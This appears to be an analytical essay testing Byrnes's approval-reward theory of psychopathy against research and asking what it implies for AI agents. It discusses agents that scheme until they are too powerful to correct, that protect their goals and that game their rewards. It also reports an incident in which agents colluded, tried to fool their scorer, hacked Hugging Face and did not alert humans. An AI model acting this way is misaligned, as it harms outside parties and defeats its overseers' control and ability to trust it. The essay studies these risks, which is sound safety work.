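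He could reply that a virtuous victim wins admiration as well as pity. A woman who tells her colleagues how bravely she has coped with a cruel landlord may enjoy their respect more than she minds their pity. That's a fair point, but it also means these studies don't test the pity play properly. A better test would offer people the same sum to tell a story that made them look pathetic and one that made them look impressive, and measure how much extra they demanded for the pathetic one, which should be less for callous people.

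The pity play can have practical downsides even for sociopaths, so Byrnes's claim that it has none for them is too strong. *People who signal victimhood are seen as having more manipulative traits* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which observers formed worse impressions of people who talked publicly about their suffering, including of their work and their fitness to lead. A calculating person who wanted a promotion would have reason to avoid the pity play even if being pitied didn't bother him.

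The pity play is a much less reliable sign of psychopathy than Stout suggests. Suppose that 1% of people are psychopathic, that 60% of them habitually seek pity, and that only 5% of everyone else does. Among 10,000 people there would be 60 psychopathic pity-seekers and 495 others, so about nine in ten pity-seekers would not be psychopathic. Ok and colleagues, quoted in PsyPost's *New study suggests people with dark personalities weaponize victimhood to gain advantage* (2021), similarly cautioned strongly against concluding from their results that everyone who signals virtuous victimhood has traits such as Machiavellianism.

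### A self without an anchor

In a note added to his account of approval reward in May 2026, Byrnes wrote that at least some sociopaths seem to lack a firm sense of self to anchor them. He thinks a weak approval reward is part of the reason.

Byrnes's argument starts from how people picture themselves. Ana can feel a pain in her knee without picturing herself, but when she thinks of herself as someone with a bad knee, she half-imagines how she looks from outside, which brings a trace of approval or disapproval. Suppose her friends admire people who go for long walks and laugh at people who read in bed. Thinking of herself as a walker then feels good, and thinking of herself as a reader feels bad. She comes to regard walking as what she really wants and reading as a weakness, even if she enjoys both equally. Byrnes thinks thoughts like these add up to a stable idea of who one is. Someone with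 little approval reward would still have likes and dislikes, but would have less reason to call some of these desires her own and disown the rest.

A lawyer who writes as M.E. Thomas gives a description that fits this well in Clearer Thinking's *A conversation with a sociopath* (2024). According to Clearer Thinking, a licensed psychologist diagnosed her as a prototypical psychopathic personality. She says that other people's behaviour varies from place to place but stays close to an anchor, which she lacks. She accepts that she is charming and deceptive, but she knows this the way she knows her shoe size, as a fact about her that doesn't feel like part of who she is.

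Thomas also says that she is easy to manipulate because she never thinks, "I'm not the type of person who would do that." She explains her lack of guilt the same way. She suggests that people feel guilty about lying when they think of themselves as honest, and she has no such image of herself for a lie to contradict. Insults rarely bother her either. All this is close to what Byrnes would expect, but he wrote his note after she had described it, so it doesn't count as a successful prediction.

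The order of causes is also unclear. Byrnes thinks a weak approval reward prevents a firm self from forming, whereas Thomas thinks her lack of a self came first and prevents her from feeling guilt. She attributes this lack of a self partly to her early childhood. Her parents told her that she cried almost constantly as a baby and that they left her alone in a room, and she says her father treated his children as extensions of himself. She can't remember her infancy, and neither explanation can be tested with a single case.

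One episode in the interview is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view. Thomas walked down a broken escalator in a Washington metro station, and a worker told her off and tried to shame her. She felt no shame, but she was overcome by what she calls "gray rage". She followed him through the station, imagining choking him, until she lost him in the crowd, and was exhausted afterwards. She says other psychopaths she knows react to much the same triggers, such as a stranger telling them not to smoke near a doorway.

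Low arousal should make her feel a stranger's disapproval only faintly, whether she sees him as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes could say that she was reacting to an attempt to dominate her, which is roughly how she sees it, but he would then have to exempt the drive behind that reaction from low arousal too. She also doesn't fit neatly into either of his two groups of people with ASPD, because she seems to have the low-arousal group's indifference to opinion and the anger group's temper.

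Other callous people seem to have a very firm sense of self. *Psychopathy the self*, an online article written partly with an AI system, proposes several types based on its author's conversations with friends who have psychopathic or narcissistic traits. One type has no felt self, and the article gives Thomas as an example. People of another type have a rigid identity built around control and care about hardly anyone's opinion. These types are only hypotheses, but if the second exists, people can build a stable self without much approval. Byrnes partly allows for this, because he accepts that a self-image can be attractive for reasons unrelated to other people. The more often that happens, the less we can infer about approval reward from a missing self.

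The article also casts doubt on a common defence of the hypothesis, that psychopathic people want approval only for what it brings. The author noticed that friends of the controlling type usually described their own kindness as a tactic. On reflection, one of them said she was sometimes being strategic but at other times simply liked the person. The tactical explanation came more easily and protected her from seeming soft. If callous people misdescribe their motives in this way, a man's claim to care about praise only because it is useful is weak evidence that he doesn't enjoy it.

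### Approval as the motive for long plans

Byrnes thinks that approval also keeps people working towards distant goals. He gives the example of an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because he wants to become a doctor in 15 years. The student can't have learned from experience that being a doctor is rewarding, because he has never been one. Also, if he valued things 5% less for each month he had to wait, qualifying in 180 months would be worth 0.95¹⁸⁰, or about 0.01%, of its full value to him today.

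Something must therefore make the class attractive now, and Byrnes claims it is almost always approval. The student tells his friends about his plan, or imagines how impressed they would be. The table uses invented numbers to show what would happen if his approval reward fell to a fifth of its usual strength.

| What he could do today | The activity itself | Approval, real or imagined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
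| Dull chemistry class, usual approval reward | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Dull chemistry class, approval reward at one fifth | −3 | +0.8 | −2.2 |
| Exciting card game, approval reward at one fifth | +2 | 0 | +2 |

With the weaker approval reward, he would still say he wanted to be a doctor, and might mean it, but he would skip the class to play cards.

Many of Cleckley's patients did well for a while and then abandoned their work. *Psychopathic Personality*, an encyclopaedia article that draws on his book, describes people who do this in the middle of success, on what looks like a trivial whim, and so lose the things they say they want most. Their goals seem ordinary, but their motivation to keep going fails.

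However, impulsivity is a simpler explanation for the poor planning. Someone who can't resist a card game may fail chemistry even if he values his friends' admiration. Hare's checklist includes an item for lacking realistic long-term goals, which belongs to the Lifestyle facet because people's scores on it tend to correlate more with impulsivity and irresponsibility than with callousness. If a missing approval reward caused both callousness and poor planning, the item should correlate strongly with the Affective facet. The two facets do correlate, so a group of very psychopathic patients will include many poor planners even if callousness doesn't contribute to poor planning.

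Some philosophers argue instead that psychopathic people are as detached from their own distant future as they are from other people. On this view, the student would skip the class because the doctor he might become feels like a stranger to him, and more approval would help only if it came immediately.

It is also doubtful that most long plans depend on approval. Curiosity, fear of ending up poor, or a wish to prove a hated teacher wrong can get a student through a chemistry course. In a discussion thread, *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected for*, Byrnes himself contrasts pride in one's virtues with the desire for an outcome, such as getting to a particular restaurant, and says that pride doesn't immediately lead to anything as impressive. A person with no approval reward would still desire outcomes, and those desires might be enough to sustain a plan.

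Byrnes expects some people without approval reward to plan unusually well. He writes that when someone works on a long plan that wins no approval, others tend to assume they have a hidden motive or are a Machiavellian sociopath, and he thinks sociopaths really are a bit more like this than most people. He also mentions a former boss he considers a high-functioning sociopath, who became head of research at a major American university. His theory thus seems to explain both people who drift and can't finish a course and people who scheme for years to get a post.

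The two are compatible, because the enjoyment of approval pushes people towards admired plans and away from shameful ones. Someone who doesn't enjoy approval should more often give up on dull but respectable plans, such as a medical degree, and more often persist with lucrative plans that others disapprove of, such as a long fraud. Poor impulse control should disrupt both kinds of plan about equally. Researchers could test this by giving callous people two equally tedious and equally well-paid tasks, one that their friends would admire and one that they would find embarrassing, and recording when the participants quit each task.

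### Successful psychopathy

Cleckley saw most of his patients because their lives had fallen apart, so his cases exaggerate how often psychopathic people fail. He knew this, and his book also has sketches of people with milder or partial forms of the condition, including a businessman who worked hard between drinking sprees. Later researchers have looked for "successful psychopaths", but some use the term for people with good careers and others for anyone who has avoided prison.

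Babiak and colleagues (2010) used Hare's checklist to assess 203 managers and executives whom their companies had chosen for development programmes. About 4% scored 30 or more, a higher share than in most community samples. Companies rated managers with higher scores better on charisma and strategic thinking, but worse on teamwork and overall accomplishments. These managers apparently knew how to win approval and had used it to get ahead, but did less of the work that a long plan requires. Because they had already been promoted, the study cannot show how many people with similar traits never got that far.

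Psychopathic traits look less useful in studies that don't start from a group of successful people. Ullrich and colleagues (2008) studied about 300 men whom researchers had followed since their childhood in South London. By the age of 48, psychopathic traits had not helped these men gain wealth and status or form good relationships. Among 793 Germans early in their careers, Spurk and colleagues (2016) found that those with more psychopathic traits had lower salaries, held fewer leadership positions and were less satisfied with their careers. Narcissists earned more, which fits Byrnes's view that wanting approval helps people get ahead, if narcissists do want approval more than others do.

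Neither result shows that callousness was the part of psychopathy that held people back, because impulsive people lose jobs too. Lilienfeld and colleagues (2012) separated some of the traits in a study of 42 American presidents, using personality ratings from historians and biographers. Presidents with more Fearless Dominance were generally rated as better leaders, while those with more impulsive and antisocial traits were not. This suggests that boldness helps and poor self-control does not, but the effect of callousness remains unclear.

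Self-control can also improve in people with strong psychopathic traits. Lasko and Chester (2021) analysed data on 1,354 young people who were followed for seven years after committing serious offences. Those who began with more psychopathic traits showed steeper gains in impulse control, especially if they later reoffended less. Some of this difference may arise because people who start with little self-control have more room to improve. Still, if psychopathic offenders can learn to restrain themselves, poor planning is probably not a fixed consequence of lacking a reward from birth.

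Ishikawa and colleagues (2001) reported the result that fits Byrnes's view least well. They recruited men from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and compared 16 psychopathic men with criminal convictions, 13 psychopathic men who admitted to crimes but had avoided conviction, and 26 men without strong psychopathic traits. Each man had to give a short speech about his own faults. The convicted men's heart rates rose less than the ordinary men's, as Byrnes would expect. But the men who had avoided conviction showed a larger rise in heart rate than the ordinary men, and also did better on a test of planning and mental flexibility.

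Byrnes could argue that the men who had escaped conviction planned better because they had normal arousal, and therefore a working approval reward, but he would then have to accept that they were psychopathic without the low arousal he regards as the root of the condition. The finding needs replication because it comes from only 13 men, and a racing heart during a speech could reflect effort as well as concern about the audience. A larger study could select successful and unsuccessful men with equally high scores on the Affective facet, then measure how their bodies react to a stranger's praise and how much they would pay to hear it.

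## What psychopathy shows about agents without an approval reward

Byrnes uses psychopathy to illustrate how AI agents might behave without something like approval reward. Evidence about psychopathy is much more relevant to some steps of this argument than to others.

### From psychopaths to AI agents

Byrnes guesses that approval reward leads about 99% of people to follow norms, and to punish those who break them, as an end in itself. He thinks psychopaths follow norms only when they benefit from doing so, and someone like that would keep looking for ways around the norms.

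A reinforcement-learning AI agent has only the rewards its programmers give it, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write one that works like human approval reward. Researchers haven't settled how approval reward works in people, and an AI wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human society. Even if someone solved these technical problems, competition might discourage companies from using the solution.

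An agent that is rewarded whenever someone sees it behaving well can still have reason to misbehave when it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose a cleaning robot gains 3 by taking a shortcut that breaks a rule, and loses 10 if its owner notices, which happens with probability p. The shortcut is worth 3 − 10p to the robot, so it will take the shortcut whenever p is below 30%. A human cleaner might face the same gain and penalty, but also lose 4 from imagining what the owner would think. The shortcut is then worth 3 − 10p − 4 to him, which is negative even if she has no chance of noticing.

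The last step in the argument is that a capable agent without an approval reward will be ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning and planning algorithms search for whatever actions achieve an objective. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and an agent whose objective is to make someone happy might drug that person. He says researchers who worked with these algorithms before language models took over know this from experience.

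This last step comes from how the algorithms work, and it would stand even if psychopaths enjoyed approval. Byrnes would lose an illustration but keep his main reason for expecting ruthless AI. Psychopathy matters more for his idea that something like approval reward could make an AI agent safe. If callous people have a normal approval reward and are callous anyway, there is good reason to doubt that idea. In surveys of adults, callous people enjoyed admiration about as much as others did, which counts against the idea more than it counts against his prediction of ruthless AI.

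Psychopaths are also a poor guide to goal protection, one of the behaviours that worry Byrnes most. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to protect that goal, since it is less likely to cure cancer if it stops wanting to. Byrnes thinks people are more relaxed about their goals changing because they want to have the desires their friends admire, and friends often admire personal growth. An agent without approval reward should therefore guard its goals more closely. But M.E. Thomas, the lawyer, says she has no anchor and is easy to manipulate, which is almost the opposite. Other psychopaths may be more single-minded, but lacking approval reward evidently isn't enough to make a person protect a fixed goal.

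### Why institutions survive a few psychopaths

Byrnes uses the 99% figure to explain why courts, armies and tax offices work. He thinks these institutions survive because nearly everyone who works in them takes pride in following the rules and will go to some trouble to expose the few who don't. Checks and balances would fail, in his view, if everyone were looking for a way to cheat. For example, the people who guard the weapons could agree to stop paying taxes, or vote counters could sell the votes.

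Fraud could become much easier as the proportion of officials who don't care about the rules rises. Suppose a fraud succeeds only if three officials keep quiet, and an official keeps quiet only if he doesn't care about the rules. If 1% of officials are like this, the chance that three random officials all are is 0.01³, or one in a million. If AI agents that don't care about the rules take over half of the posts, the chance rises to about 50.5% for each post and about 13% for all three. If such agents fill every post, only the fear of punishment can stop the fraud, and the same agents would decide the punishment. Real fraudsters choose their accomplices, so one in a million is too low, but the danger would still grow quickly.

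Nobody has measured the 99%, though. It is roughly 100% minus the usual estimate for clinical psychopathy, based on the assumption that psychopaths are the people who lack approval reward. Officials may also be honest out of sympathy for potential victims, fear of prison, or habit.

Byrnes points out that a good constitution doesn't turn a deeply corrupt country into Switzerland, because its norms have to change too, which supports his claim that laws alone are not enough. But people in corrupt countries presumably have approval reward as well, and it may help keep corruption going there. A policeman whose colleagues all take bribes and despise anyone who informs on them will find it unpleasant to be the exception. Approval reward makes people uphold whatever norms the people around them value. An AI agent with a working approval reward could therefore still behave badly if those around it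 value bad norms.

### Missing approval or missing sympathy

Byrnes says psychopaths also lack sympathy reward, so their behaviour can't show what happens when only approval reward is missing. The table gives invented values for two acts that nobody will discover. Stealing from a stranger is worth 3 to the thief, minus 4 if he has sympathy for her and another 4 if he imagines what others would think. Breaking a dress code at home harms nobody and is worth 1 in comfort, minus 2 if he imagines others' disapproval.

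| Rewards the person has | Value of the secret theft | Value of breaking the dress code | Who is like this, according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and approval | −5 | −1 | Most people |
| Sympathy only | −1 | +1 | Few or none |
| Approval only | −1 | −1 | Few or none |
| Neither | +3 | +1 | Psychopaths |

With these numbers, either reward is enough to prevent the theft. Only the person who has neither steals, so comparing him with most people can't show which reward keeps them from stealing. The result would be the same if sympathy prevented nearly all serious harm and approval only affected minor things, such as how neatly people dress.

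People who have one reward without the other would be much more informative. The reader who told Byrnes that she had almost no concern for others but a strong drive to be liked may be one of them. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), she says that she has knowingly done things that seriously distressed people she loves, and that cruelty can give her a rush of pleasure. She has also learned to act kindly fairly reliably. If her description is accurate, wanting to be liked improves her everyday conduct but does not reliably protect the people closest to her. But she is one person, and she also describes autism, suppressed emotions and bursts of anger, any of which could affect how she treats others.

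The confound weakens Byrnes's explanation more than his warning, because an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would lack both sympathy and approval reward, which puts it in the same row of the table as the psychopath. The confound matters more to anyone deciding which rewards to give an agent. An agent with only an approval reward might neglect people whose opinions it never thinks about, while one with only a sympathy reward might override people's wishes for their own good.

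Byrnes is considering adding both. He suggests that programmers could make the agent treat everyone as a friend, so that it would never enjoy anyone's suffering. He thinks such an agent could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. A harder problem is that an agent that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people, because in his theory people sense others' feelings by briefly simulating them. He therefore thinks the agent may need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

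### How psychopaths differ from AI agents

On Byrnes's theory, most psychopaths should have a faint approval reward, whereas an AI agent could have none. Studying psychopaths may therefore understate the effects of removing the reward entirely.

Psychopaths still have most other human drives, including hunger and lust, and some may have a strong drive to feel feared. An AI agent has no obvious reason to enjoy frightening people, so it might be less cruel than a psychopath when cruelty has no use. But human appetites can be satisfied. A con man who has eaten well and bought a house may leave people alone for a while, and he will eventually grow old and die. An agent whose objective is to increase a company's profits has no such stopping point, and it may never lose interest even if each extra pound matters less to it than the last. If it values money as the logarithm of the amount, for example,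 doubling its money always adds the same value, log 2, whether it starts with a thousand pounds or a billion.

Most psychopaths also live among people who do have social rewards. Their neighbours report them and their employers dismiss them, so they have practical reasons to behave better. If most of the agents in some part of the economy were AI systems without these rewards, there might be nobody to report bad behaviour. This also suggests that judging such agents by how psychopaths behave would make them look safer than they are. However, much of what a psychopath gains comes from other people's trust, and agents that all expected to be cheated would trust each other less. That would protect them from one another, but it wouldn't protect people who still trusted them.

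Psychopaths rarely act together because each mainly wants things for himself, whereas copies of one AI system could all have the same objective and cooperate without affection or loyalty. But developers can observe AI agents in ways that nobody can observe a person. They can run the same agent through a situation a thousand times and read the reasoning it writes before it acts, though this is informative only if the written reasoning accurately reflects what the agent does.

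The most important difference between psychopaths and AI agents may be impulsivity. Many of the psychopaths researchers study are in prison partly because they plan badly. In *What's your take on why Approval Reward was selected*, a reader wondered whether the laziness and impulsivity of sociopaths meant that agents without approval reward are generally less capable. Byrnes answered that these traits come from the low arousal of human sociopaths and don't generalize to other agents. If he is right, an AI agent could be as callous as a psychopath without being as impulsive.

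Better planning also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. A man who can't resist stealing from his employer soon reveals that he is a thief, but an agent that plans well will wait until the theft is safe and will seek approval whenever it is useful. In the same discussion, Byrnes explains that evolution often makes people enjoy for their own sake things that an ideal planner would pursue as a means to an end, such as satisfying one's curiosity. A perfect planner could therefore reproduce most of the public behaviour that approval reward causes. The difference would appear only once a good reputation stopped being useful, and by then the agent might be too powerful for anyone to correct.

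Most of these differences suggest that a capable AI agent without social rewards would be more dangerous than a typical psychopath. They also mean that psychopaths can't show how such an agent would behave. The prediction has to rest on claims about AI that studying people won't settle, such as how well agents will plan and what they will want.

### Agents that learn by imitating people

Byrnes presents the February 2026 version of his argument as a conversation with a fictional optimist, who points out that practically none of the minds we know, human or language model, are ruthless sociopaths. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and Byrnes accepts that they show behaviour typical of approval reward because they imitate people who have it. Some pessimists call this behaviour fake or fragile. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't think language models can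 become superintelligent by imitation.

He argues that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and some other kind of AI will. To take them further, developers would have to let them learn from the consequences of their actions, which he says would bring the ruthlessness back.

To support this, Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world inside, left alone for the equivalent of thousands of years. Human beings in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. To do the same, the models would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate, so Byrnes thinks they would have to select ideas by results. Ideas that had worked would gradually replace what the models had learned from people.

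A reader objected that human inventors also learn from results, and their social instincts keep them from becoming ruthless, so a model that imitated the whole human process of invention might keep those instincts too. Byrnes replied that models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate the learning process well enough to apply it to a completely new subject.

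The reader has a good point that if people can learn from results without becoming ruthless, such learning does not make ruthlessness inevitable. The question is whether a model's social motives would survive this kind of learning. Byrnes's claim that they would fade is plausible but untested, because nobody has tried training on the scale it concerns. Developers already train language models with reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, so today's models are not pure imitators.

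In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether safe AI needs human-like motives. He suspects that the motives of current models may be quite strange. But he thinks an agent can be safe if it reliably refuses certain actions, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown, whatever its reasons. He compares this to software that recognises cats differently from the way people do but is still reliable enough to use.

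On Carlsmith's view, whether an agent goes rogue depends on how satisfied it is with its legitimate options, how averse it is to the rogue ones, how much it fears failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. A psychopath may be bored with the legitimate options, uninhibited about the rogue ones and unafraid of failing. An AI agent without approval reward could in principle have a strong aversion to rogue acts from some other source. Carlsmith admits that an agent might get around such an aversion by finding a harmful act that it doesn't quite cover, and that people will find strange motives harder to predict. His argument shows that an agent without approval reward isn't necessarily ruthless, but it doesn't show that such agents will be safe.

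### Personality tests for language models

Researchers have tried to measure psychopathic traits in language models directly, usually together with narcissism and Machiavellianism, the other two traits in what psychologists call the Dark Triad. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes a study that gave GPT models the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire. The models scored above the human average for Machiavellianism and narcissism, despite their safety training. The paper doesn't list psychopathy among the raised scores. If high narcissism meant the same thing in a model as Byrnes thinks it means in a person, the result would suggest an unusually strong desire for approval.

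A language model's answer to a psychopathy questionnaire probably doesn't mean the same thing as a person's. When a man agrees that he enjoys embarrassing others, he may be remembering times when he did. A language model has no such memories, and its answer may reflect what people in its training text tend to say, or what sort of character the prompt suggests. The training text probably also includes discussion of the questionnaire. A model that evades the questions by always choosing the middle option would probably get a high psychopathy score, as would one that answers at random.

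*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models distort their answers on these traits, treats human tests given directly to models as unreliable. It uses TRAIT, which turns questionnaire items into thousands of everyday situations and has the model choose what to do. This is an improvement, because a choice is closer to behaviour than a self-description. But the situations are still fictional, so the answers don't show that the model would act the same way in a real one. A model that says it would return a lost wallet could be concerned for the owner, trained to give respectable answers, or aware that it is being tested.

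*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) examines a model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular ideas. The model answered 140 items from four questionnaires, including the SRP-III, a version of the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale. It answered once in the role of a manipulative person without remorse and once in the role of a kind and honest one, and the researchers compared its internal activity in the two roles. They found differences only when the model explained its view in two or three sentences, not when it merely agreed or disagreed with an item. The features that most clearly distinguished the manipulative role included ones for manipulation and control and for disregarding society's expectations.

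Unlike a questionnaire, steering a model by changing such features could show what causes its behaviour. But the method finds the features the model uses to portray a callous person, which it could do without being callous itself. The prompt for the manipulative role also combined exploiting people, feeling entitled to special treatment and having no remorse, so the comparison can't isolate psychopathy from the other two traits. It doesn't show whether a model in its normal role values anyone's approval either.

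An ordinary questionnaire records only whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with each item. In this model, those short answers showed no usable difference between a ruthless character and a kind one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents' behaviour when a task tempts them to misbehave is better evidence. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the three work for METR, which tests AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research.

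OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test in which each had to exploit a particular flaw in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and many began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

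The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked in their reasoning whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part, and another kept using stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third acknowledged the attack was out of scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

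This is a serious problem for the optimist. Although 700 is a small share of tens of thousands of agents, most of the others never found the message board and so never faced the choice. At the height of the attack, the vast majority of the agents using the board were taking part. Agents that behave well in ordinary conversations can evidently still break into another company's computers when they can't complete a task honestly.

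He has better replies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weaker evidence about the models the public uses. The investigation was also limited, because Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts and based some findings about ethical reasoning on samples of only 10 to 30.

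The agents also don't closely resemble psychopaths, because they were strikingly considerate towards one another. They shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, apologised for false alarms, and took little advantage of each other's work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. One agent had access to somebody else's email account and considered writing to a researcher to ask for private data. It asked the others for permission and dropped the idea when one of them objected that this would be manipulating a real person.

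These generous agents may have given up less than it seems. Several of those that sacrificed themselves believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing a forbidden answer. The agent that devised one of these risky experiments withdrew from its own version because running it might have made the agent fail the task. Agents built from the same model may also help each other because they are all trying to beat the same scorer, rather than for anything like approval.

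Still, the pattern resembles norm-following within a group more than an absence of social motives. The agents deferred to the group's rules about who was in charge of what, and at least one took its peers' attack as a reason to join in. If language models have picked up something like approval reward by imitating people, it may have made this attack worse, much as wanting to fit in can lead a new policeman to take bribes.

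The incident fits Byrnes's account of agents that pursue an objective by any available means, but it doesn't establish why these agents did so. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to prioritize passing tests above everything else, or they may have been imitating hackers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to rerun the models and search the training data for similar episodes. Retraining the models without parts of that data would test the causes more directly. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), calls the attack a major warning shot, which seems right as a judgement about safety, whatever the cause.

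### Whose approval would count

The agents listened to each other's objections but did not consult a human. Readers of Byrnes's work had already raised a version of this problem. An AI agent might have an approval reward and still disregard human opinions, just as people don't care whether birds approve of their lunch, although birds have preferences too.

Byrnes's theory makes this a real possibility. In *Social drives 2*, he says that someone's disapproval may have no effect on a person who sees them as unimportant or as an enemy. The reaction also weakens as the stakes fall. Suppose an agent's response to its developer's disapproval has a strength of 10 while she can shut it down, and shrinks in proportion to her power over it. Once she has a hundredth of that power, the response has a strength of 0.1. The approval reward would then be weakest when people had little power over the agent,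 which is when they would need it most.

Programmers would not have to copy the human brain exactly, so they could prevent this by fixing the importance of human beings at a high value. Byrnes thinks no one can answer the question without a much more detailed design, and he strongly doubts that approval reward would work in a very capable AI.

One of those doubts is that the agent could game its reward, as people do. Byrnes observes that powerful people tend to surround themselves with flatterers because their company feels good, and that someone whose friends dislike his interests may find new friends. An AI agent might have far more control over whom it dealt with and what they believed. It could hide its mistakes or persuade people to admire whatever it was going to do anyway.

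Human approval reward offers some protection against the first of these, because even imagined disapproval is unpleasant. It offers much less against the second, because an agent that has really changed what people admire can imagine them knowing everything and still being pleased.
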